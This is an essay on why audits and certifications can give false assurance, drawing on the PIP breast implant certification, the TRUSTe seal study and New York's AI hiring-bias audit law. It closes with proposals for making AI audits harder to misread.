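In 1989 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter surveyed auditors, company managers, financial analysts and members of the public in New Zealand about what auditors should do and how well they did it. She attributed 34 per cent of the gap between expectations and perceived performance to unreasonable expectations, meaning duties that would cost more than they were worth. Another 50 per cent came from duties that auditors could reasonably perform but that no law or professional standard required. The remaining 16 per cent came from poor performance of existing duties.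 On these figures, better explanations could close only about a third of the gap, although auditors tend to attribute it to public ignorance. Closing the rest would require stricter duties and better work by auditors.

Explanations of an audit's limits also reach few people. In a 1993 Australian study, Gary Monroe and David Woodliff found that students who took a one-semester auditing course came to believe that auditors carry less responsibility than they had thought. Most people who rely on audits never take such a course, and many don't read the report either. Glen Gray and colleagues held focus groups with bankers, analysts and private investors for a 2011 study and found that they mainly checked whether the auditor had given a clean opinion and skipped the standard text explaining the audit's limits.

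The gap between what an audit shows and what readers think it shows is probably wider for AI, because auditors and readers have no settled standard to refer to. For example, if readers believe that auditors under the White House accord will check whether models work as intended, they will take a pass to mean much more than a check of controls can show.

### PIP's breast implants

Between 2001 and 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not cleared for use in the human body. According to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*, up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received the implants, which ruptured more often than other brands.

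The implants carried the CE mark, which manufacturers need to sell medical devices in the EU. To use the mark, PIP had to appoint a notified body, an organisation authorised to check manufacturers' compliance. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a different company from TÜV SÜD, which certified the Brumadinho dam. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's design file and audited its quality system, the written procedures PIP was supposed to follow when designing, making and inspecting its implants. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

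Comparing PIP's gel purchases with its output might have exposed the fraud. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that a French appeal court later held that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" between the two. To use invented figures, if each implant holds 300 grams of gel, 100,000 implants need 30 tonnes. A company that has bought only 10 tonnes from its approved supplier must have filled most of them with something else. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly compare the computing time the company has paid for with the training runs it has declared.

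Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed in 2012, and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. A German appeal court rejected her claim. It held that certification was not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical devices directive required (case C-219/15).

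In February 2017, the EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, though they had the power to do all three. They did have to stay alert, and to take all necessary steps if they found evidence that a device might not comply. The court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), adds that notified bodies are involved in order to protect the end users of medical devices. Under the ruling, national law determines when a notified body must compensate those users, and Schmitt lost her case in Germany that June.

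Patients who correctly understood that the certifier was there to protect them could therefore still wrongly assume that it had to inspect any implants. The duty to act on evidence of a problem doesn't close this gap, because an auditor who never checks the invoices is less likely to find such evidence.

TÜV Rheinland's defence has some force. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company explains that PIP gave its auditors extensive false documents, and that the rules required it to verify procedures, not to test finished products. French criminal courts found that TÜV Rheinland was itself a victim of the fraud. In the civil courts, the Aix-en-Provence appeal court found no fault in 2015, but held the company liable in February 2021, after France's highest civil court had overturned the first ruling. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021)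 described this as the first time an appeal court had found it liable. In May 2023, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, the highest court confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. It also set aside parts of the appeal rulings and sent the case to another appeal court, in Lyon.

The EU responded to the scandal by requiring unannounced audits at least once every five years. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting them to cases where the notified body has a specific reason, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). The change would save honest manufacturers money, but under such a rule TÜV Rheinland might never have made a surprise visit to PIP, since it apparently suspected nothing before 2010.

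### Power's audit society

The British accounting scholar Michael Power offered a general explanation for such cases in *The Audit Society* (1997). From the 1980s, British governments and companies set up audits of hospitals, schools, universities and other organisations. Auditors could not observe all this work directly, so they checked each organisation's own system for controlling it. Power called this the "control of control". Organisations adapted by producing the records that auditors wanted to see. An auditor who saw only those records could then pass an organisation whose service was poor.

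Power thought that such audits often produce comfort more than knowledge, and he called them rituals of verification. He suggested that they survive their failures because, after a scandal, people usually blame the particular auditor and demand more auditing, and seldom ask whether auditing could have prevented the harm. The PIP case closely fits his first point, because TÜV Rheinland checked procedures and documents but did not examine the silicone.

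Power's argument is weaker when applied to auditing in general. He worked mainly from British institutions and did not measure how much harm audits prevent. Randomly assigned workplace inspections reduced injuries in California, and pollution fell in Gujarat when auditors had good reason to report their measurements honestly. In both places, inspectors or auditors examined the hazard itself as well as the paperwork. Power's criticism therefore applies most strongly to audits that test only whether an AI company follows its own framework, and least to those in which the auditor also tests the model by attacking it.

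### A seal that attracted untrustworthy websites

Weak companies may want a certificate more than strong ones do, because they have more trouble winning trust without it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this with two seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. He looked up about half a million popular sites in ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, signed up at each with a new email address, and installed the programs on offer. SiteAdvisor marked a site down for sending large amounts of email, distributing spyware or linking to bad sites.

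| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy | Share | Share among uncertified sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine Privacy | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests. Sites with the BBBOnLine seal did better, which Edelman attributes to its more detailed checks on applicants. But only three of those sites were untrustworthy, so the difference could be due to chance.

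A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who understood this would have treated the seal as a mild warning. Hundreds of companies paid for the seal year after year, so they evidently expected it to reassure visitors. TRUSTe advertised that one client's registrations had risen, but its terms prohibited visitors from relying on its certifications.

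Edelman argues that such a seal can survive if people learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were well-known, trustworthy companies, and later applicants benefited from the reputation they had built. By his measure, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 sites in January 2006. This trend is less certain than the main comparison because he had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

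TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had first had to change its policies, practices or website. This may be true without contradicting Edelman, because TRUSTe certified how a site described and handled personal information. Its rules did not limit the volume of email or the kind of software a site could offer, so a certified site could still send its users large amounts of junk mail. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, thought SiteAdvisor's tests came closer to what users cared about. TRUSTe's checks were also less thorough than it claimed. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped its promised annual review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

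The same kind of selection would change the earlier calculation of the chance that a passed AI system is flawed. If half of the systems submitted for a voluntary audit were flawed, compared with 20 per cent of all systems, the same audit would leave 23 per cent of the passed systems flawed. A certified system would then be slightly more likely to be flawed than the average system, even though the audit had caught most of the flawed systems submitted. Compulsory audits avoid this problem, provided companies can't decide whether the law applies to them.

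### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 gives companies much of that choice. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, the figure compared with 0.8 in the four-fifths test, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply even if it publishes ratios far below 0.8.

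For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. We can't tell how many of the others broke the law, because New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets these conditions, and two employers with the same software can have different duties. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

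Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail that test. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If 40 of 100 audits were unfavourable, and employers published 90 per cent of the favourable ones and 10 per cent of the unfavourable ones, the public would see 58 audits, of which only 4, or 7 per cent, were unfavourable. Employers have a motive to withhold unfavourable audits because these can help someone suing them for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

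In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection, of all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and the results were less uniformly favourable. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Each audit reports ratios for many groups, so the overall share of ratios below 0.8 could still be low, but employers do publish some unfavourable results.

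In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditor left those applicants out of the ratios. For example, a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women gives women a ratio of 0.9. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 45 in 150, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for the audits that disclosed enough data and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that this is an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28 per cent.

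Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets auditors use invented test data when they have too few real records, and one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. An employer may also post an audit based largely on other employers' applicants. Yet one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured biases did not influence its screening features, and early news reports described the law as making companies prove that their software was free of racial and gender bias. One auditor's reports stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

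The New York State Comptroller, the state's public auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and judged it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office in its review.

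The city mostly waited for complaints and received very few. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that the city had not checked whether its complaint system worked. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline and found that 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Rejected applicants also can't easily complain about a tool they don't know exists. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, let alone that their tools were fair. The department has since agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

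Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu call this danger audit-washing in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute. By analogy with greenwashing, the term means using an inadequate audit to make a harmful system or practice look acceptable. They argue that requiring audits won't prevent this unless lawmakers also specify who conducts them, what they cover and which standards they apply. New York specified some of this, including the formula for the ratios, but still left employers free to decide whether the law covered them.

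A weak audit can do more harm when it has legal value. Connecticut's SB 5, whose rules on hiring tools take effect in October 2027, lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, though it does not require bias audits. This rewards employers who test their tools carefully, but unless judges examine the quality of the tests, it could also reward employers who buy superficial audits.

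### When confidence increases use

Even an audit that makes a system safer can increase the total harm, because

expected harm = number of uses × expected harm per use

If an audit halves the risk per use but use triples because people trust the result, expected harm rises to 1.5 times its previous level (3 × 0.5). An audit that reduces the risk per use by a fraction r lowers expected harm only if use grows by a factor of less than 1 / (1 − r). That limit is a doubling of use when the risk is halved, but only about 11 per cent growth when the risk falls by a tenth.

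People may also supervise a system less after it passes an audit. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in its advice to a doctor, who catches 90 of them, so 10 reach patients. After a successful audit the system makes only 50 errors, but the doctor checks less carefully and catches only half. Even if the doctor uses the system no more often, 25 errors now reach patients instead of 10.

Supporters of AI audits expect wider use of AI systems to be one of the main benefits. Brundage and colleagues write that auditing would allow more confident investment and deployment, especially in high-stakes sectors, and recommend building it into public procurement for fields such as health and defence. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* suggests that effective audits could increase public trust and spread the technology, and lists false confidence and "safety washing" among the limits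 of auditing. If a certificate leads hospitals to adopt a system, it can increase both how often the system is used and how much harm each failure does.

More use is not necessarily bad, since the benefits grow too and the new uses may replace something worse. Suppose a system causes 10 injuries in a million uses. After the audit it causes 5 per million, but people use it 3 million times, so injuries rise from 10 to 15. If the extra 2 million uses replace an older service that caused 8 injuries per million, total injuries across the two services fall from 26 to 15. A regulator therefore needs to know what people did before they adopted the audited system.

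Nobody appears to have measured how much an AI audit increases use or reduces vigilance. Research on road safety suggests that people don't always respond to protection by taking more risks. In a 2003 study of American seat belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant evidence that drivers who wore belts drove less carefully. But this may not apply to AI audits, because many AI systems are safe only if someone checks their output, while a seat belt needs no attention once it is fastened.

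### Experiments on AI labels

Few experiments have tested how labels or audits change people's trust in AI, and their results differ. In a 2023 study, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label increased their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially in high-stakes situations. Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues reported in 2024 that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among participants who trusted the issuing organisation. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood this kind least.

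Neither study shows whether labels help people distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones. An experiment could test this by giving people several systems with known error rates, some with accurate audit reports and some without, and recording how often they follow bad advice. It could also vary the scope and date of the reports to see whether people notice when an audit is narrow or old.

The second result supports one reply to the worry about false assurance, that people may trust unaudited systems just as much. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots before anyone had audited the companies that made them. If an audit wouldn't change how these people behave, it can't give them much extra false confidence, and any flaw it removes is a gain. This reply is convincing for casual users, but less so for hospitals, insurers and government departments, which may wait for an auditor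 to approve a system before using it. If they misread the audit, they may use the system where a mistake does the most damage.

### Making audits harder to misread

A graded result, such as Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, indicates how thorough an audit was, but readers may take a high level to mean that the company is safe. Auditors could avoid this by always printing the level beside the finding, for example "moderate assurance that the safeguards against cyberattacks are weak".

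Stating the scope helps only if people read it. Financial auditors have stated their limits in every report for decades, and the focus groups suggest that readers skip them. Auditors should therefore put the scope in the headline result and on any badge the company may display. A badge that says "cyberattack safeguards tested, October 2026" is less likely to be misunderstood than one that says "audited", and the auditor's contract should forbid the company to shorten the wording. A short label still can't explain everything, and a company's marketing staff may describe the audit in their own words, as the vendor in New York did. The auditor should be free to correct such descriptions in public.

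Expiry dates prevent a company from advertising an old result indefinitely, but they can lead people to assume that nothing important will change before the date. An AI model may change within weeks, so an expiry date works best as a backstop, alongside conditions that end a finding early. EU law currently limits certificates for medical devices to five years. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* says the Commission's December 2025 proposal would generally abolish that limit while keeping periodic reviews, and expects the EU to adopt the law in the second quarter of 2027. Notified bodies could still suspend or withdraw a certificate, but they would have to find a reason to do so, whereas an expiry date makes the manufacturer prove its case again.

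Publishing negative findings would do the most to correct the impression that published audits give in New York, where readers can't tell how many bad results employers have withheld. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, that the agency publish them in one place, and that old audits stay available when new ones appear. Several employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. For AI developers, a public register like this would also need to record audits when they begin, so that a company could not quietly abandon one that was going badly. Auditors could report that they had found a working attack without publishing its details.

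Certifiers have less reason to adopt these remedies voluntarily, because strict standards can drive customers away. BBBOnLine's more demanding privacy seal had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman examined it, and BBBOnLine later closed it to new applicants. Edelman suggests that certifiers should be liable when they fall below a reasonable standard of care, and that regulators could publish the complaints they receive about certified companies. Readers could then compare a certificate with what happened to the people who relied on it.
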